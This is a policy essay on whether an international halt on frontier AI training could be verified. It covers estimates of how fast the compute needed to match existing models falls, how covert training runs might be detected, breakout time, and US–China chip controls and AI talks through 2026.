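Catching up is a remedy only if the danger comes from one state having a better model than the others. It would not help if a secret run produced a system that nobody could control, because a rival that matched it would only produce a second one. Wasil and colleagues report that many experts think safeguards against a loss of control may require years or decades of research.

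To prevent this, other states would have to detect the run and stop it before it ended. If inspectors detect the four-month run in the earlier example after two months, states have two months left for diplomacy, sanctions or sabotage. How long other states need to match the model no longer matters. Wasil and colleagues therefore want verification to give "early and reliable" warning, before a state gains any meaningful unauthorised advantage.

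Quick catch-up could increase this danger by letting more states and companies attempt such a run. If each undetected run had a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, ten independent runs would together have an almost 10 percent chance of causing at least one.

A defender of tolerance could reply that missing one run need not be disastrous, because a secret project might need several runs to build a dangerous system, and each would give inspectors another chance. If they had a 30 percent chance of detecting each run, they would detect at least one of four about 76 percent of the time. States could also set the ceiling well below the level at which control becomes doubtful, so a small violation would be harmless. But nobody knows where that level is, and the safety margin would shrink as training became more efficient.

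Governments that fear losing control of AI have less reason to cheat, because they would be among the victims. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated is more likely to cheat. If it wants an advantage over its rivals, knowing that they could catch up quickly might persuade it that a secret run is not worth the trouble. But if it goes ahead anyway and loses control of the system, the other states' ability to build the same system will not help them.

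## Does quick catch-up make a sudden breakout more likely?

Quick catch-up makes it easier for a state to match an existing model in secret, because the training compute needed to do so falls every year. Estimates range from threefold to 60-fold a year, and even the lowest rate would soon weaken a fixed limit on training compute. It is much less help to a state that wants to get ahead of everyone else, because nobody can copy a capability that does not exist yet, and going beyond the frontier has usually taken far more chips, which are harder to hide.

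### How fast does catching up get cheaper?

Catch-up algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a capability that already exists. If one developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP and another matches it a year later with 10²³, the rate is tenfold per year. Despite its name, the measure includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms.

The best-known estimate is a threefold fall each year. Anson Ho and colleagues published it in 2024, using language models from 2012 to 2023 and counting only the first large training run. In 2025 Ho and colleagues made a new estimate from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and arrived at sixfold. They assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as follows:

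*C* = *k* × log₁₀ *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the number of points gained from ten times as much compute, and *b* is the quality of the software (algorithms and data). If *b* rises by Δ*b* points in a year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of 10^(Δ*b*/*k*). For example, if ten times the compute adds 10 points and a year of better software adds 8, the compute needed falls by a factor of 10^0.8, or about six.

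The result depends heavily on *k*. To estimate it, Ho and colleagues needed models that differed in compute but not in software, and they had only 12, all from three generations of Meta's Llama. Some statistical estimates have a different weakness. Epoch AI describes one that assumed software progress depends only on time, as if every company had equally good software at any given moment. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make the estimate much too high or too low.

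Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who also co-wrote the draft treaty, used a more direct method in December 2025. He grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. For each score, he found the least compute any model had needed to reach it and measured how fast that minimum fell. The median drop across score levels was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward levels with better data was about 60-fold. He forecast a 20-fold drop for the following year, with an 80 percent chance of it being between 2-fold and 200-fold.

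Two of Alibaba's Qwen models illustrate how rapidly the training compute needed to reach a given score can fall. The second came out seven and a half months after the first, used about a tenth of the compute and scored higher. At that pace, the compute needed would fall about 40-fold in a year.

Comparing single models can also give absurd results. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, and the two performed similarly although GPT-5 used around a fifth of the compute. If the compute needed for a given level of performance fell fivefold every month, it would fall more than 200-million-fold in a year. In Scher's data, the rate varied from about twofold at one score level to 30,000-fold at another.

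Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, criticised the estimate in an exchange with Scher. He first argued that it depended on two models that used unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. When Scher removed both, the higher figure fell from about 60 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and Shah accepted that he was wrong. His other criticisms have held up better. He considers the method unreliable because its results vary so much with small choices. Newer models may also look more efficient than they are, because developers tune them for benchmarks and test questions leak into the training data. Even so, Shah agreed that threefold is too low. His own forecast for the following year implied a fall of about 13-fold, not far from Scher's 20.

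| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 times | 2 to 50 |
| Scher's forecast, 2025 | 20 times | 2 to 200 |

The ranges are too wide to put much confidence in any of the central figures. But the methods, which have different weaknesses, all suggest that the compute needed falls at least severalfold each year. Tenfold a year is a reasonable working figure, though states negotiating an agreement should also check that its limits would still work if the compute needed fell faster.

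### What happens to a fixed limit?

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitors those above 10²². If a capability costs *C* FLOP today and the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, its cost drops below a limit of *M* FLOP after

months = 12 × log(*C*/*M*) / log *r*

R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is four times the first limit and 400 times the second.

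| Yearly fall | R1's capability drops below the ban in | It drops below monitoring in |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15 months | 5.5 years |
| 6 times | 9 months | 3.3 years |
| 20 times | 6 months | 2 years |
| 60 times | 4 months | 1.5 years |

Even after the compute needed to train such a model fell below the ban's threshold, a developer could not train it freely. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to give written approval for any run between that threshold and the lower limit. They would also check that the training code used only methods on an approved list.

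The greater problem is a hidden run, which would need fewer chips or less time each year. The next table gives how many days two small groups of chips would need to match R1, based on the draft's assumptions about how fast an H100 can train.

| When the run starts | 100 H100s | 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 468 | 2,923 |
| After a year of threefold progress | 156 | 974 |
| After a year of sixfold progress | 78 | 487 |
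| After a year of 20-fold progress | 23 | 146 |
| After a year of 60-fold progress | 8 | 49 |

The draft allows groups of up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Scher and colleagues chose that number partly because 16 chips would take two years to complete a run at the banned level, which makes cheating with them impractical. Few individuals own that many, so the limit would not affect hobbyists. But after a year of 20-fold progress, 16 chips could match R1 in less than five months. To keep the original protection, the parties would have to lower the limit to about five chips after a year of threefold progress, and to less than one chip after a year of 20-fold progress.

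The head of the treaty's technical body could lower the limits immediately for thirty days, after which the United States and China would have to agree to keep the lower limits. Repeated cuts would eventually bring ordinary computers under the treaty. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be morally wrong to try.

### Would progress slow down during a halt?

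The draft also restricts research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips, so that its limits stay useful for longer. Developers could still work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold. That equals roughly two years of progress at the threefold rate, and such a jump might come with little warning.

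The compute needed to catch up might fall more slowly during a halt, even without a research ban. Some inventions help more as training runs get larger. In one set of experiments described by Epoch AI, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If much of the measured progress comes from using such inventions in larger runs, progress should slow when runs stop growing. Researchers would also lose the large experiments that show which ideas still work at scale, and followers would have no new frontier models to learn from.

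However, these experiments were tiny, and the researchers had to extrapolate across five orders of magnitude to reach the size of recent models. Epoch AI also thinks better data may account for most of the progress. Developers could keep improving their data during a halt by using existing models to write and filter it. A halt would therefore probably slow the fall in cost without stopping it.

A research ban would be harder to check than a limit on chips, although fairly few people are involved. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom a few hundred may be essential. Inspectors could interview them, track their job changes and place auditors in high-risk organisations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 promising ways to check compliance, some aimed at covert projects. But Scher and colleagues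 concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could probably work on a new kind of AI unnoticed.

### Matching the frontier and passing it

The rates above all describe capabilities that someone has already reached. A follower knows that the goal is attainable, and it can often train on the leader's outputs (distillation). Epoch AI points out that distillation lets a developer reach an existing capability with less compute, but doesn't let it reach a higher one with the same compute. To pass the frontier, a developer needs larger training runs, better methods of its own, or both.

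A thousand H100s could match R1 in 47 days and would draw about 1.3 megawatts (MW). But they would need almost 13 years for a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times Epoch AI's guess for OpenAI's o1. To finish that run in 47 days, a state would need 100,000 H100s, which draw about 130 MW according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

Developers can also improve models without larger training runs. Epoch AI notes that the best models recently improved for about a year without much growth in training compute, probably because their developers had better data. But those developers had plenty of chips for experiments, while a covert project with 1,000 chips could try far fewer ideas.

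Secretly catching up could still prepare a team for a breakout. By repeating what others have done, the team would gain experience, working software and a strong model to help build the next one. It would then need chips for only one large run. Other states might not notice the project until that run began, which would leave them only weeks to respond instead of the months or years the whole project took.

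### What can inspectors find?

Inspectors can find large data centres fairly easily. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. Cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes a data centre from other buildings. Scher and colleagues think 100,000 chips would be easy to find and 10,000 probably easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that groups of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

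The draft sets deadlines for registering groups of each size, starting with the largest.

| H100s or equivalent | Days to train at the banned level | Deadline for registering such groups |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 | Day 100 |
| 16 | 731 | Year 2 |

Except for the largest groups of chips, each registration deadline falls at about the time the chips could finish a run at the banned level, or shortly before. But more efficient training could let them finish well before the deadline. If the compute needed had fallen 20-fold by the time the treaty began, 100 chips could produce an equally capable model in about six days but would not have to be registered until day 100.

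A site too small for satellites to detect reliably also becomes more useful over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. With threefold catch-up progress as well, a 10 MW site would be almost five times as useful for matching existing models after one year. With 20-fold progress, it would be 32 times as useful.

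Inspectors can use sales records to look for chips that satellites cannot detect. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It has located the buildings that house about 15 percent of the total, though it looked only for large sites and used public sources. Hundreds of thousands of chips, possibly millions, have no known owner. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Most of these chips probably do ordinary commercial work, but a covert project would need only a small fraction of them.

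New chips are much easier to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces nearly all advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. Three companies make the special memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today and will probably remain so for some years. If inspectors tracked all new chips, a cheater would have to rely on chips it had hidden before the agreement began. That stock would shrink, because AI chips usually last only a few years.

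People may be more likely than buildings to expose a secret project. A data centre needs technicians, suppliers and researchers, and the draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. But smaller projects involve fewer people. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that well-hidden data centres would be hard to find through inspections and similar methods if their operators kept strict secrecy.

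The draft also lets a party request an inspection of a suspected site. If every member of the treaty's Executive Council agrees, the host country must grant access within 24 hours. The council's first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, but the other side still wouldn't know what was at the site.

A cheater might avoid attention by spreading a run across many small groups of chips. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation of such runs. Because of the results, MIRI added a memory limit to the draft's definition of a group that states must register. MIRI calculates that the change would nearly double the cost of training a frontier-scale model this way and require five times as many sites. The cheater would need tens of thousands of sites,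 all visited by technicians, so MIRI thinks the operation would be highly unlikely to stay secret. However, the simulation extrapolates to sizes nobody has tried, and a state that only wanted to match an older model would need far fewer sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips would be the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous training runs become smaller. Monitoring declared chips and tracking new ones should keep working for longer. They considered only what is technically possible and left out consumer chips, so enforcement could be harder in practice.

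### When could a small project get ahead?

Open-weight models would give a covert project a head start. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more compute than the draft would allow, and many of these have open weights. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using such models. The draft instead bans further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for a new one. DeepSeek's reasoning training for R1 took roughly 2 × 10²³ FLOP, so it would break this rule despite being well below the limit for a new model.

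That margin is small. One hundred H100s could do the same training in about 23 days. If the compute needed for this stage fell threefold a year, a similar improvement would require less than the lower limit in about eight months, or in less than three months if it fell 20-fold a year. A project that starts from open weights is normally some months behind the best closed models. But if the best reasoning methods were still unknown when an agreement froze the large models, a small team that found them could get ahead without training a large model.

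A new approach to AI could be more dangerous, because it might need few specialised chips from the start. Scher and colleagues say their proposed agreement would not hold up if such an approach succeeded. They take the fact that brains learn from much less data than current models do as a sign that much more efficient methods exist. Nobody knows whether a small secret team could find one. The big companies have looked for better methods with far more people and chips, so a covert project would probably need luck as well as talent.

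An agreement that freezes the frontier also makes the frontier easier to pass, because it stays fixed while the compute needed to reach it falls. Suppose training a model just beyond the frozen frontier would take 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the agreement begins. If secret research cut the compute needed threefold each year, it would fall to 10²⁴ FLOP after about five and a half years. If research cut it 20-fold each year, that would take two years.

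Those times are probably too short. The rates were measured while thousands of researchers were publishing their methods and followers could study a finished example. A covert team aiming beyond the frontier would have neither advantage. Still, the calculation is a reason for caution about very long halts. Unless research also slows, monitoring that could detect every dangerous run in the first year of an agreement might miss one in the sixth.

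### Breakout time and the nuclear comparison

Arms-control negotiators have dealt with a similar problem in countries that could build nuclear weapons quickly but have not done so. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to lengthen the country's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to at least a year. To do this, the deal limited Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and its stock of enriched uranium. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran expanded its enrichment. In 2023 an American defence official put the breakout time at about twelve days.

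A similar calculation for AI is

breakout time = compute needed / (number of chips × compute per chip per day)

At the draft's assumed speed, an H100 performs about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. A state that openly left an agreement and took over 100,000 monitored H100s could finish a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 47 days. To guarantee a year's warning, the agreement would have to leave the state with no more than about 13,000 chips. After a year of threefold progress, that limit would fall to about 4,300.

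The nuclear comparison is misleading here because a fixed limit on AI chips would give less warning each year as training became more efficient. A fixed limit on centrifuges could preserve Iran's breakout time as long as the centrifuges didn't improve, since the amount of uranium needed for a bomb hardly changes.

Scher and colleagues considered destroying AI chips and the factories that make them, so that a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI, and they think good monitoring can make up for the shorter breakout time. Their draft agreement lets the Executive Council limit chip production and gathers chips at known sites, where other states could disable them more easily.

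*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a commentary on *AI 2040*, treats the collapse of an agreement as a bigger risk than a covert project. It suggests preparing for "mutually assured compute destruction", so that states could remove each other's chips from use if the agreement failed. Ranking collapse as the bigger risk is plausible, because a state that leaves openly can use all its declared chips, while a secret project has only the chips it managed to hide.

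Thomas Schelling described the nuclear version of this danger in *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009). He warned that countries in a disarmed world would keep plans to rebuild their weapons quickly and to attack each other's nuclear facilities. In a crisis, each would fear that another had already started rebuilding. The first to have a few bombs could threaten the rest, so each would have a reason to hurry, even if none wanted a war.

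States with idle AI chips could face the same pressure. If a rival can finish a dangerous run in 47 days, a government that suspects one has started can't wait months for proof. Quick catch-up shortens the rival's likely lead, but it also lets more countries join the race to restart. A government that believed even a few weeks' lead could be decisive would have the strongest reason to move first.

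An AI halt would differ from Schelling's disarmed world because states would keep and use their existing models. Every major power would therefore enter a race already well equipped, and existing models could help some of them defend against a new one. But a country could deploy copies of a new model faster than it could build more bombs, because it could immediately copy the model onto every suitable chip it owns, whereas each additional bomb requires more uranium.

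## Have governments asked for less control since DeepSeek-R1, or more?

Since January 2025 the American government has mostly tried to keep China further behind. It has restricted chips, although it loosened its rules before tightening them, and has threatened companies that distil American models. China has objected to the restrictions and called for cooperation on safety. The two governments have begun a new dialogue on AI, but they had still not agreed on any limit to training when their leaders met in Shenzhen in November 2026, so there was nothing to verify.

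### Looser chip rules, then tighter ones

The most sweeping American plan, the AI Diffusion Rule, dates from just before R1. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, in its last days. The rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and put new controls on some model weights. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), industry and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The administration also restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China that year, then reversed its decision.

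In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes export rules, gave China a legal route to better chips. It agreed to consider licences case by case for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker equivalents, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*. Exporters had to certify that enough chips remained for American customers, an independent laboratory had to test every shipment, and buyers had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely. On the same day President Trump put a 25 percent duty on such chips when they pass through the United States. Allowing these sales and taxing them suggests that the US government did not think a few months' lead would decide everything.

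Later rules closed gaps in export controls. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a third country. BIS let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had (BIS, 2026). According to Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), the guidance came during a period of uncertainty that followed the announced end of the Diffusion Rule.

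The rule of 16 November 2026 targets renting, the main way Chinese companies use American chips. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's calculation that this amount equals about 750 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so a customer can't avoid the limit by splitting a job between them. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule can cover chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies. Operators who were already renting chips to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Singapore,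 Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on.

The limit is generous by the standards of an arms-control agreement. At 750 H100s, it is 47 times the 16 that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites. At the speed assumed in that draft, 750 H100s could match R1 in about two months. The rule should make it harder for Chinese companies to train frontier models, but it would do little about the small, hidden runs that worry treaty inspectors.

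Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the same rule formally removed the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. Nobody had enforced that control, so little changed in practice. But obtaining a model's weights is the quickest way to gain someone else's capability, so a government worried mainly about a sudden breakout would have had a reason to keep some control over them.

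Domestic politics also affected the timing. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the industry's most prominent opponent of the chip controls, had resigned earlier in November. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that Beijing had expected tougher rules ever since. Members of Congress were accusing the Commerce Department of doing too little, and BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the new rule.

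Even then, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, Trump told Fox News that the United States might allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. That would keep China a few years behind in chips without cutting off its supply.

### Distillation and the threat of sanctions

The White House addressed distillation in a memo on 23 April 2026. On 23 July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, warning that if Chinese firms' covert distillation amounted to theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", according to the Straits Times. The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a special licence to receive American goods covered by the export rules. In September American authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial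 scale.

In October the U.S. government ordered civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. Chinese developers may lose some customers as a result, but the order doesn't stop them from training models. China's Commerce Ministry called the order discriminatory and a typical case of stretching the idea of national security too far, according to People's Daily Online's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

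Although Chinese officials defend distillation, the American threats seem to have had some effect. One person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that Chinese developers had asked their regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its output.

### China's answer to the chip rules

China objected to the November rule within a day. The Commerce Ministry threatened "countermeasures" if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026), and the Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion. Both said it went against what the two countries' leaders had agreed.

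China could retaliate by restricting minerals. Its suspension of a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero advised Beijing not to bring back its controls on rare earths, because that would wreck the trade truce. She thought it should negotiate with the friendlier members of Trump's team instead.

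China is also trying to rely less on American chips. Bessent, defending his government's policy, told CNBC that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s because they were building up their own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind". If he is right about the orders, the January loosening shortened the American lead less than it might have.

### How large a lead would be enough?

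People who argue about American policy mostly accept that China is some months behind, but they disagree about how the United States should use that time.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, argues for speed on the grounds that "every month counts". This makes sense if nobody knows how long a leader would need to turn better AI into lasting power, since any month lost might be the one that mattered. But the same reasoning would apply to a lead of any length.

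Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, calls for tighter chip controls and action against distillation to lengthen the American lead, and suggests that these might "lock in a 12-24 month lead". Anthropic doesn't expect either side to win the race for good. It argues that when rivals are closely matched, companies release models without enough testing and governments are afraid to regulate. It also thinks safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large.

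The lower end of Anthropic's range is easier to believe than the upper end. The company cites an estimate that with stricter controls the United States would have about 11 times as much AI computing power as China. At the rate the Institute for Progress (IFP) uses to convert compute into time, that would be a lead of about 11 months if China gets no help from distillation or other copying. A 24-month lead would require nearly 170 times as much compute as China. Anthropic would answer that more chips also allow more experiments, and that AI will increasingly do the research, so an advantage in compute should lead to a larger advantage in algorithms. IFP's rate is based on past progress and would not reflect that effect.

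Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a longer lead over China would let democracies slow AI development by more. If they slow down by more than their lead allows, Chinese projects will pull ahead. For example, if the United States is seven months ahead and works at half speed for a year while China continues at full speed, it gives up six months of progress and has a one-month lead left.

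The ChinaTalk article of December 2026 questions that last condition. It compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides close behind another to avoid the wind. When the leading companies slow down, Chinese companies have fewer new models to learn from and may slow down too. In the same example, if this slowed China by a quarter, the year would set the United States back three months instead of six. The article concludes that the United States could probably regulate its own companies without an agreement with China.

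On this view, quick catch-up is no reason to tolerate secret runs or to fear a breakout. A leader that can slow down alone doesn't need to verify what its follower is doing until the follower catches up. The leader would then have to reach an agreement or return to full speed. A follower that made its own discoveries would also slow down less than one that relied on the leader's.

Zilan Qian, who works at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that any lead will feel large enough for the United States to slow down. On a visit to Washington, she heard several people say that stricter controls would make the country comfortable with slowing down. When she asked them how far ahead it would have to be, nobody had a clear answer.

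Qian thinks the problem is largely psychological. When tests show that China is behind, people point to another Chinese advantage, such as electricity, data or the spread of its open-weight models. She finds many of these claims misleading. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power is of little use without advanced chips. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

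Anxiety is probably only part of why people can't say how large a lead would be enough. Another reason may be that nobody knows how quickly a leader could use its AI against others, and any fixed number of months would become outdated as research speeds up. Still, Qian's question is a fair test for anyone who promises to slow down later, because someone who wants a larger lead but can't say how large hasn't committed to anything.

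Many of the participants have money at stake. Anthropic would gain from controls that hold back its Chinese competitors, whether or not those controls improve safety. Sacks comes from technology investing, which does well when AI companies grow quickly. Nvidia wanted to sell chips to China, and Huang argued against the controls. These interests are a reason to rely more on the measured lags than on anyone's interpretation of them, though they don't make the participants' arguments wrong.

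### What have the official talks produced?

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round of the new US-China AI dialogue in September 2026. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the two countries agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about major AI incidents and to meet again before the end of the year.

In a November speech, Bessent said he expected the US and China to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control of them, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

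Such a channel could be valuable in a crisis, but it is not verification, because it depends on each government to report its own accidents. A government secretly training a forbidden model would have no reason to use it.

Leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) group met in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. The Chinese official who chaired the preparatory talks said members had reached a consensus on using AI safely and responsibly (Stan, 2026, *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China's Chen Xu says*). Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety. Trump told the meeting that he opposed "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle the technology (Associated Press, 2026, *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk*, WFTV).

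Trump and Xi also met separately, and Trump told NBC afterwards that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for superintelligence. He did not define "minimum" because they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Bessent was more definite the next day, saying in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that both leaders had agreed neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Such an agreement would also be very hard to check. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but they would need access to another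 country's military command to learn whether a person approved an attack.

Public accounts of the summit mention no ceiling on training, no inspections and no exchange of data about computing power. They also give no figure for how much undetected training either government would accept, which is unsurprising because a state can decide how much cheating to tolerate only after it has agreed to a rule. The two governments scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November, eight days after the leaders met.

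### Do these policies reveal what governments believe?

American policy since R1 broadly fits the belief that short leads matter. Officials would have less reason to risk a trade truce over rented chips if they thought it made little difference whether China matched an American model after seven months or twelve.

But the lag doesn't explain the policy changes well. It stayed roughly the same from early 2025 to late 2026, while the government dropped one set of chip rules, allowed better chips to be sold to China and then tightened its controls again. Industry pressure, the hope of revenue, disputes between departments and the fall of Huang fit the timing better. Chen Hong, a scholar at East China Normal University, attributed the November rule to "domestic political pressure and departmental power struggles" in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*.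 Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with its own reasons to print that view, but the account is consistent with reports from American and other outlets.

It is also hard to tell from China's position what its government thinks about leads in AI. Xi and other Asian leaders want countries to share AI fairly and to regulate it. A government could ask for this because it believes in common rules, or because it is behind and wants access to the leader's technology.

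The chip controls have nevertheless produced some of the monitoring that an agreement would need. Exporters to data centres abroad now have to keep records of the customers and their owners, and independent laboratories test chips bound for China. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. Inspectors looking for a covert training run would want this information. At present it goes mainly to the United States, and China learns nothing in return about what American companies are training.
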